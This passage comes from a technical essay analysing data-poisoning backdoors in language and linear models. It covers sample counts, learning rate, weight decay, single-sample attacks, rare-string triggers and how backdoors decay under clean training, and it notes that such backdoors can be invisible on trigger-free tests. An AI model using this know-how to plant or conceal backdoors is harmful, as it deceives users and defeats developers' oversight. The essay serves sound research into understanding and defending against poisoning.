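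Their other results fit this explanation less well. If the number of poisoned samples needed were inversely proportional to the learning rate, as the explanation implies, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth would raise that number 16-fold. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90, only 4.5-fold. The mismatch is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains the model.

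In Pythia, attacks needed more poisoned samples when the samples were packed more densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poison. In a linear model trained with ordinary gradient descent, dense packing shouldn't increase the number of samples needed. But it could with optimisers such as Adam, even if the features don't change. These optimisers adjust each step to the size of recent gradients, so ten poisoned samples in one batch don't produce a step ten times as large as one sample would.

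Weight decay could also make the fraction matter again in very long training runs, because it shrinks the trigger weight at every step, including steps without poison. Once the effect of early poison has faded, the trigger weight depends on how often new poison arrives, which is the fraction θ.

### When one sample is enough

Peinemann and colleagues study the extreme case of k = 1. Their attacker doesn't see individual training samples, but knows how many there are, the maximum length R of an input, the architecture, the training method and a bound on the model's outputs. The linear models minimise

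½‖β‖² + C · (sum of the losses on all samples).

Because the losses are added up and not averaged, keeping C fixed as the data grow is equivalent to keeping Λ fixed.

For a linear classifier and a direction in which clean data have no component, the theorem requires the poisoned sample to be longer than 1/√C, however large the dataset is. If the developer averaged the losses instead of summing them, C would be proportional to 1/n, and the required length would grow as √n. A hundred times more data would then require a sample ten times as long, as in the linear law with θ = 1/n. For such a classifier and direction, the poisoned model gives exactly the same answers as a clean one on inputs without the trigger, so testing it on those inputs can't reveal the backdoor.

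Most directions overlap with clean data. For a random direction, the required length grows roughly as nτR, where τ is a bound on the cosine between the poisoned sample and any clean sample. The growth is linear in n because the proof allows for the possibility that all clean samples counteract the poisoned sample at once.

This worst case is very pessimistic. For 50,000 pictures with 3,072 colour values each, τ has to be about 0.09, so the linear guarantee would require a poisoned sample more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean picture. In the ridge formula, the variance of the clean data counteracts the poison, and the required strength grows only as √n. If that variance is spread evenly over all directions, closing 90% of the gap would take a sample at most about 12 times as long as the longest clean picture. On CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues backdoored a network with five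 hidden layers using a sample no longer than the longest clean picture. But the pattern they added at test time was about four times that length, and they didn't study whether anyone would notice it.

Their theorem for networks of rectified linear units also requires a length that grows roughly in proportion to n. It has no special case for directions absent from the clean data, perhaps because a poisoned sample that is perpendicular to all the clean inputs still overlaps with them in the hidden features. Clean samples can therefore affect the output on the poisoned one once the later layers are training. If only the first layer trains, perpendicular inputs don't influence each other at the start, because the tangent kernel contains their inner product, which is zero, as a factor.

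The theorem therefore shows that one sample can be enough, but not that the same trigger keeps working as the dataset grows. It also provides little information about feature learning because it limits how far the weights can move. Peinemann and colleagues describe their results as particularly relevant to the lazy regime.

### Is a rare string an unused direction?

In a linear model that uses a separate feature for each string, a string that never occurs in clean text is exactly an unused direction. Suppose instead that it occurs in m clean documents. With a feature that is 1 when the string is present and 0 otherwise, the ridge formula becomes approximately

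shift = r · k/(k + m + Λ).

Only the clean documents that contain the same string now counteract the poison. If the string appears in one clean document per million, then with k = 250 and Λ = 100 the shift is 71% of r in a corpus of a million documents, 56% at 100 million, and 2.4% at 10 billion. The required number of poisoned documents would therefore look constant until natural occurrences of the string became numerous compared with k and Λ.

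Language models break a rare string into tokens that may also occur in ordinary text, and represent each token by a list of numbers, rather than having a separate feature for every string. Clean data can therefore affect the response to the trigger even if it never contains the complete string.

Souly and colleagues tested how precisely their models recognised the trigger by showing them similar strings. The fine-tuned Llama models mostly ignored these strings. Pythia models trained on batches of pure poison mistook them for the trigger more often, but quickly stopped doing so when trained further on clean text.

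The backdoor also weakened when clean training continued. In one Llama experiment that trained on the poison first, the attack success rate was close to zero after 100,000 harmless instructions. In a linear model, if clean samples don't use the trigger direction, they leave the trigger weight unchanged, so only weight decay could reduce it. With the learning rate used here and a weight decay of 0.1, even 32,000 steps would shrink the weight by only about 15%. A linear model could still explain the result if the harmless instructions had strengthened refusals in general, so that the same trigger weight was no longer enough to overcome them. Otherwise, clean training must have changed the network's response to the trigger itself.

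The reverse order had another effect that is hard to reconcile with an unused direction. Twenty poisoned samples could install a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, and they worked better at the end when fewer harmless samples had come before them. In the simple linear model, earlier clean samples would not affect how quickly the trigger weight grows. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that the harmless training changed the weights in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn. That would fit a tangent kernel that changes during training, although generally stronger refusals could also contribute.

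In Hu and colleagues' largest model, a rare string worked as a trigger on 10.5% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for ordinary-looking text. We would expect the opposite if rare strings were simply unused directions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ordinary text was part of the user's request while the rare string came in additional material, but moving the rare string raised its success only to 12.5%.

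The ridge formula in learned features may explain this. Success depends on the size of kα² relative to the total resistance, so a direction with no clean variance helps the attack little if the trigger barely moves the network's features along it. A network trained on a lot of ordinary text may respond strongly to a familiar kind of phrase and weakly to a string that rarely appeared in that text. The rare string would then meet less resistance but also have a smaller α. Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the later clean training may have affected the two triggers differently.
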